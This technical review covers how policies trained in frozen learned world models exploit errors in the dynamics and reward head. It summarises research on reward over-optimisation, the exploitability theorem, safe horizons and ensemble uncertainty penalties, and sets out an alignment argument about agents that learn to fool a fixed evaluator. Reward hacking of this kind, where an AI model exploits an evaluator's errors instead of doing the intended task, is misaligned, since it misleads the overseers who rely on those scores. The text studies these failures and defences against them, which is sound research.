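An engineer would normally check a reward head on held-out recordings before freezing it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues study what such a check can establish. They compare a reward model's average error on the data distribution with the regret of a policy trained on that reward model, which is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible.

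"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, provided the data cover every state and action. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. This can happen whenever the states and actions of some bad policy make up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model can then give the maximum reward to everything this policy does and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, as a fraction of the range of rewards, but the bad policy is optimal according to the model.

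Suppose that action A, which gives a reward of 1, makes up 999 of every 1,000 recorded steps, and action B, which gives 0, makes up the remaining step. The reward head predicts the correct reward for A but predicts 3 for B. Its average error is only 0.003, which would look excellent in a test, but the policy that maximises predicted reward always picks B and gets no reward.

The average error has to be below 0.001 to guarantee that the policy picks A, because B overtakes A only if the errors on the two actions add up to at least 1, and an error on B counts for a thousandth in the average. If a thousand different worthless actions shared that one step in 1,000 equally, the average error would have to be below one millionth. If B never appeared in the data, even an average error of zero would not guarantee that the policy picks A.

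So the tolerable error depends on how well the data cover the rarest thing a policy could do. High accuracy on recorded behaviour, which WMPO's success classifier achieves, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on videos that a policy has learned to produce.

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy. In the earlier calculation for Dreamer 4's behavioural prior, for example, the policy still often chose a worthless action that players had rarely taken.

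A policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the comparison data meet a coverage condition. Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed this in 2023 for reward models that are linear in known features, a result cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). MOPO uses much the same remedy, but applies it to the dynamics instead of the reward.

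### How far to optimise against a fixed reward

The theorem concerns the worst case, but language model researchers have measured the typical case, because they often train a chatbot's policy against a fixed reward model learned from human preferences. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran an experiment whose design later studies followed. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the data, then trained a smaller "proxy" model on those labels. They trained the policy against the proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

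They measured optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. With d = √K, the gold score of the simplest method, which samples many answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, followed the curve

gold score = d · (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when K is 25 and is back to zero when K reaches 100. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Researchers call the falling part of the curve over-optimisation.

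Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy models lead to higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes Gao and colleagues tried. Ensembles of reward models are a common remedy, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents them as one practical way to account for uncertainty.

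Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the data consist of M comparisons. They prove that no policy can beat the starting policy by more than

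σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit has two parts because either K or the amount of labelled data can constrain the policy. The K part arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The other part depends on the number of comparisons, M, which involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. As far as the data show, a response that appears in no comparison is worth only the average, however highly the proxy rates it. So the policy can do no better than picking the best of roughly 2pM labelled responses.

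The gain therefore grows slowly with more labels. If one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, the gain is at most 2.0 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 3.6 with 300,000. The useful amount of optimisation, K, also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, from about 1.9 to about 6.4. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K by this rule. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

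They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added noise to the labels.

The bound is better at explaining why gains stop than why they reverse. In this theoretical model, a policy that drifts to unlabelled responses falls back to the average, but the Atari agents that exploited a frozen reward did worse than a return to the average would suggest. In practice, reward errors can lead a policy to unusually bad behaviour.

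The setting is also simpler than policy training in a world model, because the policy makes one choice per prompt. An agent in a world model makes hundreds of choices in a row, and the divergence at each step adds to the total. A policy that differs from the recorded behaviour by a KL divergence of only 0.02 per step reaches a total of 6.7 over 333 steps, Dreamer 4's effective horizon. That would use up all the divergence that 300,000 comparisons allowed in the example above. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that small departures from the data at each step can add up to a lot of optimisation.

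### The argument against optimising a fixed evaluator

Some AI alignment researchers doubt that better data or a smaller K would solve the problem for very capable agents. Their argument concerns any design in which one part of a system proposes plans and aims to get high grades for them from another part.

A mother who wants her son to work hard at school could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he gains from anything that fools her, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and he gets better at finding them as he gets cleverer. If he cares about working hard, he can still misjudge what that requires, but he gains nothing from the mistake and would want to correct it.

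An agent that maximises a reward head's output is like the second child. It treats any plan that the head overrates as a good plan. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a search over all of them will include the head's worst errors. The head would have to score every plan correctly, or at least not too generously. Proponents of the argument consider this unrealistic even for an evaluator smarter than the agent, though they expect much less trouble when the agent chooses among a few simple actions. They would rather build agents that value the outcome itself.

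One reply is that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to instil the right values, and that can go wrong in the same way. If a trainer mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real diamond and rewards the agent for showing it, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. It will then pursue them as skilfully as the other agent pursues high grades. The conflict is now between the agent and its designers rather than between two parts of the system.

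Defenders answer that values can be good enough without being perfect, because an agent uses its values to guide its search and does not search for their weak points. Critics respond that an evaluator also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it can withstand the particular agent optimising against it. They add that it could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, and could improve along with the agent. On this view, the argument works against simple, fixed evaluators that face an enormous range of plans.

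A frozen reward head is that kind of evaluator. It receives a latent state without any record of how the policy arrived there, and it cannot improve. The critics' best remaining defence is that the head may be good enough for the optimiser used with it, which only experiments can settle. Results from the six Atari games in which freezing did no great harm support this defence, but results from the other three do not.

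The argument needs care when applied to a trained policy, because it concerns what an agent wants, and its proponents stress that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. Dreamer 4's policy never uses the reward head after training, so it cannot search for plans that fool the head while it plays. But training reinforced whatever the head scored highly, and this can teach a policy to exploit the head's errors even if the policy has no desire to fool it, as happened with the agents that exploited Ibarz and colleagues' reward models.

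### Labelling imagined behaviour before deployment

Engineers could search for inputs that a reward model overrates, and have a person label them, before policy training finds them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. In the experiments, the recordings came from random policies.
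2. Use this model to construct imagined behaviour that would be informative to label.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned dynamics and the learned reward.

For step 2, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

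J(τ) + λ · ln p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the environment model and J measures how useful its label would be. A high λ keeps the trajectory realistic.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first is used to find trajectories on which the reward models disagree, and the second to find trajectories unlike any labelled so far. The third is used to find trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which provide more examples of unsafe behaviour. The fourth is used to find trajectories with the highest predicted reward, including bad behaviour that policy training might otherwise find by accident. If the behaviour is bad, the person labels it as bad and the next reward model is trained on that label. This can catch an error that every network in the ensemble shares, which a search for disagreement would miss.

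They tested the method with simulated users who knew the true reward. In one task, the agent moves around a square with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. It starts near the goal during training and near the trap at test time. Two comparison methods used labels only on behaviour in the real training environment. One generated that behaviour with a policy that maximised the current predicted reward, and the other moved the agent at random.

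ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, although the agent had never visited one to get a label, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. They wrongly predicted, for example, that moving up and to the right, past the goal, was good. Collecting labels throughout training did not help, because the policy never went near the trap until deployment. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to show this difference, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

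The car-racing game from the 2018 experiments is a less artificial test. Reddy and colleagues built its environment model in the same way as Ha and Schmidhuber's V and M, and ReQueST again outperformed the comparison methods. The comparison methods' queries mostly covered similar stretches of driving and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

The two tasks needed opposite settings of λ. In the square, the program had to construct impossible trajectories, because no realistic one from the training start would reach the trap. In car racing, using only realistic trajectories worked best, partly because a person may be unable to tell what a strange image shows. The method can collect labels for any input that its environment model can generate, but the quality of each label is limited by how well the person understands the input.

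*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world where the agent collects objects. People spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the dynamics model, and 10 hours labelling rewards. The method trained a competent agent with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of its unsafe events were mistakes by the people exploring.

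An engineer could freeze the reward model after the last round of labels, when it would be more reliable on the inputs a policy is likely to reach. But training a policy over millions of imagined steps is a longer search than the few hundred queries in step 2, and it could find a trajectory that the reward model overrates and those queries missed.

Labels on imagined behaviour also can't correct errors in the dynamics. A person who watched a fireball vanish inside the Doom agent's model would rightly have labelled the player as alive, and that label would not have corrected M.

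## Can exploitation of an imperfect model be avoided?

A frozen world model usually has errors in both its dynamics and its reward head, and policy training responds to their combined effect on imagined return. Researchers have proved upper bounds on this effect and studied whether an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly.

### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on exploration. It bounds how much one policy's return can differ between two Markov decision processes. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward head is wrong by at most ε_rew at any state and action, and the dynamics model is always within a total variation distance δ of the truth. Then

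|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A reward error of 0.01 can change the return by at most 1, while a dynamics error of 0.01 can apparently change it by 99.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the figure of 99 is about twice as large as it needs to be. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 200 steps it has counted 200% as misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

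|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_rew)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With correct rewards and δ = 0.01, the bound is 49.75. No smaller bound is possible, because some pair of environments differs by exactly this much. The α terms in MOReL's theorem have the older, looser form of the bound.

A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that is optimal in the model. In the example, this maximum shortfall is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. It falls to 18 with a dynamics error of 0.001, and to about 2 with an error of 0.0001.

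### Reward and dynamics errors together

Total variation distance treats a predicted position that is a millimetre off as entirely wrong. Timor and colleagues instead measure the distance between the predicted and true next states. They extend a 2018 result by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues, which assumed a known reward, to agents that also learn the reward.

Their lemma covers deterministic dynamics and uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Write L_f, L_r and L_π for the constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy, ε_rew for the largest reward error and ε_dyn for the largest error in the next state. If γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, then

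|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

The dynamics term is larger because state errors carry forward. A wrong prediction puts the imagined agent in a slightly different state, the policy responds with a slightly different action, and both differences affect the next state. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L_f(1 + L_π) and adds at most ε_dyn.

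With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_r = 1 and L_π = 1, the coefficient of the reward error is 1/0.1 = 10 and that of the dynamics error is 1.8/(0.1 × 0.1) = 180. An error of 0.01 in each allows a gap of 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9. If L_f rises to 0.55, the dynamics coefficient becomes 1,800, and at 0.56 the lemma no longer applies. Many robot tasks probably don't meet the lemma's conditions, because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a gripper holds a cup or knocks it over.

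Both errors are worst cases over all states and actions, including unrecorded ones, so they cannot be calculated from accuracy on held-out recordings. In the two-action example, the reward head's held-out error is zero because nobody recorded action B, but ε_rew is 3. At γ = 0.9, the imagined return can therefore be too high by 30.

Timor and colleagues use held-out error only as a practical substitute, to measure how fast the reward and dynamics errors shrink with more data. In a synthetic task, ten times as much data cut the reward error about 9-fold but the dynamics error only 1.3-fold. They also derive a formula for dividing a budget between transitions and reward labels. With worst-case Lipschitz constants, the formula overstated the best ratio of transitions to labels about 2,000-fold on one set of test problems.

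The lemma's bound is also loose. Timor and colleagues checked it on 525 small problems with deliberately altered models, and the return gap never exceeded the bound. At the median, the bound was about 65 times the actual gap (29 times on one benchmark and 286 on the other). But in a few problems the gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 isn't a reliable way to estimate the gap.

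### Reward noise and reward bias

As the first section explained, more rollouts average out random reward noise but not a systematic error. Timor and colleagues give a formula for this. If policy training estimates its gradient from K independent rollouts, then

expected squared error of the gradient = (variance of one rollout's estimate)/K + ‖∇B‖²,

where B is the total reward error that the policy collects on average, and ∇B is the direction and rate at which B changes with the policy's parameters. Random noise adds only to the first term, which shrinks as K grows. A systematic error enters through the second, which does not depend on K.

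In the two-action example, the true return has a slope of −1 with respect to the probability of B, and the average reward error has a slope of +3. Training follows their sum, +2, and so favours B, the wrong action. If one rollout's estimate of the slope has a variance of 100, the expected squared error is 10 with 100 rollouts and 9.01 with 10,000. Extra rollouts reduce the variance but leave the squared bias of 9 unchanged.

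A reward head that overestimated every reward by 3 would do no harm in rollouts of fixed length, because it would add the same error to every policy's return and the slope of B would be zero. The harm depends on how the error varies with behaviour. These results assume the rollouts follow the true dynamics. Wrong dynamics would add a separate bias, which more rollouts would not remove either.

### When a wrong model reverses a ranking

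A large error in predicted return is harmless if it leaves the order of the policies unchanged. If a model halved every policy's return, the best policy in the model would still be the best in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation as a case where the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from their true returns.

By the main theorem, a model is exploitable unless it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or equivalent to reality, meaning it ranks all policies in the true order. The theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities.

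The proof compares the slopes of the true return and the return imagined by the model. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. The true return rises by 1 per unit of x and does not depend on y, while the imagined return rises by 1 per unit of either. Increasing x slightly and decreasing y by twice as much then raises the true return and lowers the imagined one, so the two returns rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. Such a change exists wherever the two slopes point in different directions. If the slopes pointed the same way throughout even a small region, they would have to do so everywhere, because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the model would then be equivalent to reality.

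Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already proved the corresponding theorem for wrong rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their proof relies on return being linear in the reward when the dynamics are fixed, because return is then a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. Return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof does not carry over to wrong dynamics. The newer proof requires only the slopes. It includes their theorem as a special case and also covers a frozen model whose dynamics and reward are both wrong.

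Discarding bad policies does not help, because the theorem still holds for a set containing only near-optimal policies. It also holds for a set containing only policies that choose one action almost every time. The same reasoning applies to policies within a fixed KL divergence of a cloned policy, if the cloned policy gives every action some probability. A behavioural prior can make reversals smaller or harder to reach but does not remove them, much as Fluri and colleagues found for reward heads. However, the theorem may not apply to a small network, because such a network cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in every state.

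### Finitely many policies

Limiting an agent to a finite set of policies can prevent it from exploiting an imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the wrong order. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is still incorrect, but it never reverses the order of two choices of rooms. At worst, it gives two unequal choices the same score. If the robot can also act at random, the second reward can produce reversals too. It gives 0.5 for cleaning the attic half the time and 0 for always cleaning the kitchen, although the latter is truly worth twice as much.

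Skalse and colleagues prove that some safe but incorrect reward of this kind exists for any finite set of policies, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later identified. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Every strict ranking of two policies reverses along the way, and the first pair to reverse must tie before it does. The reward at that tie differs from the true one but does not reverse any ranking. The theorem does not imply that a learned reward head will be one of these safe rewards.

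The argument for rewards fails for dynamics because a transition model cannot be negated. Its probabilities cannot fall below 0 and must add up to 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. Under any dynamics, the first earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third falls in between. Wrong dynamics therefore do no harm here, because every model ranks the policies in the same order as reality. Every model is equivalent to reality in this sense, so no safe but non-equivalent model exists. This rules out a general guarantee like the one for rewards, but it does not mean that finite sets of policies are usually exploitable.

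An engineer with only a few finished policies can test the model's ranking of them directly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight robot policies in a video model and on real robots, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. The policies had learned from real demonstrations, so their training had not favoured behaviour that exploits the video model.

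Other models do worse on this test. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which understated the differences between policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an artifact. A policy trained inside a frozen model may well do both, so the model's success in ranking other policies is weak evidence that it will rank this one correctly.

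### The safe horizon

Some reversals are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines exploitation with a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. If rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

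H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a model error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this is ½ · (2 + √400) = 11 steps. The table shows how the horizon depends on the model error. Its last column gives the largest possible reversal at γ = 0.99, where the maximum return is 100.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Largest reversal at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 90.8 |
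| 0.01 | 11 steps | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1.0 |

A hypothetical robot illustrates the worst case. It earns 1 per step until it drops a tray. One grip never slips and the other slips on 1% of steps, but the model swaps their slip probabilities. At γ = 0.99, the secure grip is worth 100 and the slippery one about 50, so an agent trained in the model picks the slippery grip and loses half its return. This happens even though no predicted probability is wrong by more than one percentage point.

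For Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps, a tolerance of 1 would require a model error below about 1 in 110,000. That tolerance is strict when returns can reach 333, and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum return would allow an error of about 1 in 3,000. Shortening the imagined rollouts doesn't by itself shorten the horizon, because the value function still estimates later rewards. Lowering γ does, but a horizon of 11 steps covers only about half a second of Minecraft.

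Reversals can be much smaller than the limit. The paper compares several models of a three-state environment at γ = 0.9, using policies that differ only in how often they choose one action. One model had an error of 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. Another had a larger error, 0.81, but its largest reversal was only 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. A third, with an error of 0.14, had no reversals among these policies. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to whether it misranks the policies that matter.

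### Whether training finds the reversals

Even a large reversal does no harm if training never reaches the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the learned reward but are excellent under the true reward. Training is unlikely to find such policies, and if it misses one, the agent loses a chance to improve but doesn't get worse.

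In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true return. They built small environments such as grids and trees, mixed the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions, and optimised policies increasingly strongly for the mixture. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The problem was less severe for short-sighted agents, which fits the safe-horizon result. The percentage includes very small drops and depends on how they mixed the rewards. It does not estimate the risk in a learned world model, because the dynamics in these experiments were correct.

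Researchers have derived a rule for stopping training before the true return falls. Any such rule depends on an assumed limit on the learned reward's error, because the learned reward keeps rising even when the true return falls. An engineer working offline would have to justify that assumption without testing the policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises Skalse and colleagues' standard as too restrictive because almost no imperfect reward can meet it. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should start with a reasonable proxy and set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. If the threshold is the cloned policy's performance, Dreamer 4 did well in Minecraft. Its model probably contains many reversals, but the policy still improved.

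### What this means for frozen models

Freezing keeps the set of reversals constant, and longer training gives the policy more chances to reach one. Refitting the model can remove the reversals that the policy has just exploited, but the theorem still applies, since every refitted model that is still wrong also has reversals.

Pessimism does not restore the true ranking of policies either. MOPO's penalised return can rank a good but unfamiliar policy below a mediocre familiar one. However, someone about to deploy a robot may care more about MOPO's lower bound on the true return than about a perfect ranking.

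The exploitability theorem and the safe-horizon formula assume finitely many states and actions, but robots and video models work with continuous quantities. If the formula carried over to a deterministic continuous environment, even a tiny error in position would cut the safe horizon to two steps at a tolerance of 1. Timor and colleagues' lemma handles small distances better, but only if the environment is smooth enough.

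An engineer could also repair the model before freezing it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) collects human judgements about which of two imagined rollouts is more physically realistic, then trains the dynamics model to make the preferred one more likely. A person could use such a comparison to reject a rollout in which a fireball vanishes, but could not do so with a reward label. The comparisons focus on starting states where the models in an ensemble disagree.

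In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program supplied the judgements in place of people, and the experiment did not train a policy in the repaired model. The safe horizon depends on the worst prediction, not the average one. If the model is still completely wrong about even one transition, such as a move through a wall, the guaranteed horizon at a tolerance of 1 remains two steps.

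## Do uncertainty penalties catch the errors that matter?

A frozen model nearly always gets some transition or reward badly wrong, so an uncertainty penalty has to be large where those errors occur. MOPO's guarantee requires an estimate u that is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action the policy visits. An estimate can rank the errors correctly and still be too small to meet this requirement.

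In the two-action example, the reward head predicts 3 for the worthless action B. With a penalty weight λ of 1.5, the agent chose A because the ensemble's uncertainty estimate u was 2 for B and 0.1 for A. If u were 0.5 for B instead, the penalised reward would be 3 − 1.5 · 0.5 = 2.25 for B and 0.85 for A. The agent would then pick B, even though the ensemble still correctly ranks B as the more uncertain action.

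A weight above 5 would restore the right choice, but it would also rule out good actions. An action C with a correctly predicted value of 2 and a u of 0.4 would score 0 at λ = 5, while A would score 0.5. Raising the weight has no such side effect if u is too small by the same factor everywhere. If every estimate were a quarter of its proper size, λ = 6 would give the same penalties as λ = 1.5 with correct estimates.

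### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty about an outcome can come from noise in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the outcome of a coin toss varies however much data the model has. MOPO's theorem concerns only the model's error, and a model that correctly predicts the odds of a coin toss has no error.

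Each network in a MOPO ensemble predicts a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. The spread is an estimate of noise, while disagreement among the means is a measure of ignorance. Together they make up the ensemble's total variance:

total variance = (average of σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ).

MOPO's penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, so it can be higher for a well-studied action than for an untried one. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the data contain a million pulls. Every network predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is 1, although the networks have nothing left to learn. For a second machine with no recorded pulls, five networks predict means of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1, a tenth of the first machine's, although the five means have a standard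 deviation of 1.4.

### Why networks trained alike can agree and be wrong

Disagreement has a different weakness. Write the prediction of network i as

prediction = truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the networks share and eᵢ is specific to one of them. Disagreement depends only on the eᵢ, because b cancels when we compare one network with another. Adding networks gives a better estimate of how much the eᵢ vary, but still no information about b.

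Networks in an ensemble usually share their data, architecture and training loss, and differ only in their starting weights and data order. Suppose the recordings only cover forward leans of up to 10 degrees, and the robot moves faster the further it leans. Five networks could all extend this trend to 30 degrees, where the real robot would fall. Their speed predictions there would differ slightly, but none would predict the fall, so a policy that maximises speed would lean to 30 degrees.

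### An early comparison of penalties

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared the penalties then in use. They first trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on recordings from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They replayed those policies' imagined steps in the true simulator to measure the error of each predicted next state.

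The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other recordings | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
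| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods (LOMPO, a method for images) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

MOPO's penalty does nearly as well as disagreement, although in principle it measures noise. The simulator has no noise, so the network probably predicts a large spread where it fits the data poorly.

On halfcheetah, the correlations are clearly lower for policies that exploit the model, the case penalties are meant to handle. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties need further work to detect such errors. The test may even overstate how well penalties work, because these policies were trained without one. Training against a penalty also pushes a policy toward errors that the penalty misses.

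The penalties detected large model errors better than they detected distance from the data. A policy can therefore visit unfamiliar states with little penalty if the model is accurate there, whereas a behavioural prior discourages any unusual action. But large errors are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. For the worst 5% of errors, the total-variance penalty had an average precision of 0.40, where 1 would mean no false alarms.

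The best number of networks in the ensemble varied with the robot, the data and the penalty. Ni and colleagues consider five too few for long rollouts, because errors accumulate and make a small ensemble's uncertainty estimates less reliable.

### A disagreement penalty on robots

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied a disagreement penalty to robots. Their world model, RWM-O, has five output heads on one shared recurrent network. MOPO-PPO, their version of MOPO, trains the policy with PPO in imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

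In experiments with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot learning to walk at a commanded speed, the results depended heavily on the penalty weight λ. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed in tests, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. At 2.0 or above, it stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1.0 worked well, so the workable range of λ spanned less than a factor of four.

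They also tested MOPO-PPO with and without its penalty on a simulated Franka arm, a G1 humanoid and ANYmal D. In the walking tasks, the policies without a penalty fell and collided. In the arm's reaching task, leaving out the penalty did less harm when the data covered the task well. These results are good evidence that the penalty helps, though some of its benefit could come from lowering overestimated values at the ends of rollouts, as Sims and colleagues argue for other methods.

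The hardware evidence is more limited. The group collected about 180,000 transitions in about an hour on a real ANYmal D and deployed a policy trained on them. They report no success rate and no hardware result without the penalty. They also acknowledge that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable learning from real data. The reward is a fixed formula with ten terms, some based on foot and knee contacts. The real recordings had no contact labels, so the imagined rewards were noisy. Adding labelled simulator data made the policies more stable.

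### The right ranking on the wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released version of this ensemble, now called RWM-U, on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each. Over 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's error. Disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

However, the disagreement was far too small. If it were a well-calibrated standard deviation, 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 16% did at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the disagreement would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over 100 steps.

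A larger λ could correct for the factor of 6.6 but not for its growth. That growth may matter less than it seems, because MOPO's theory requires u to bound only the error of the next prediction from each imagined state, not the error accumulated over the rollout. But disagreement was too small even at one step, so Li, Krause and Hutter's penalty probably did not give the lower bound in MOPO's theorem. It could still have helped by steering the policy away from the worst regions.

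Singh found several causes:

- Each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so many of their errors are common to all five. Training five separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement.
- The code feeds the average prediction back to every head at each step. Letting each head continue from its own prediction raised the share of errors within the disagreement over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

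The heads' predicted spreads were even less useful. In training, the code draws a sample from each predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss is the sample's squared distance from the true outcome y. The expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ = 0, however noisy the outcomes are. After training, the spread was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The small spreads do not affect the policy, because the uncertainty penalty uses only the disagreement among the means.

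Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so how much the wrong scale costs in practice is unknown.

### Shared blind spots in latent models

The evidence is worse for models that predict latent states from images. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder, on a task where an arm pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and measured errors in pixels by using a separate network to convert predicted features into a block position.

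In familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error one step ahead, but only 0.22 by 15 imagined steps. Unfamiliar actions, the case most like a policy leaving its data, raised the error 2.6-fold by step 10 but raised disagreement only 1.2-fold.

Khan and Šiljak also changed the environment. On a slippery floor, where the block keeps sliding after a push, the error rose 2.79-fold while disagreement fell by 23%. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

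The predictors made almost no use of the block's motion, which would have revealed the sliding, so the sliding did not make their predictions diverge. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion, the released model's error on the slippery floor changed by only 2.5%. They therefore expect little benefit from a more varied ensemble. They tested one task, with predictors that had received about 5% of the released model's training steps.

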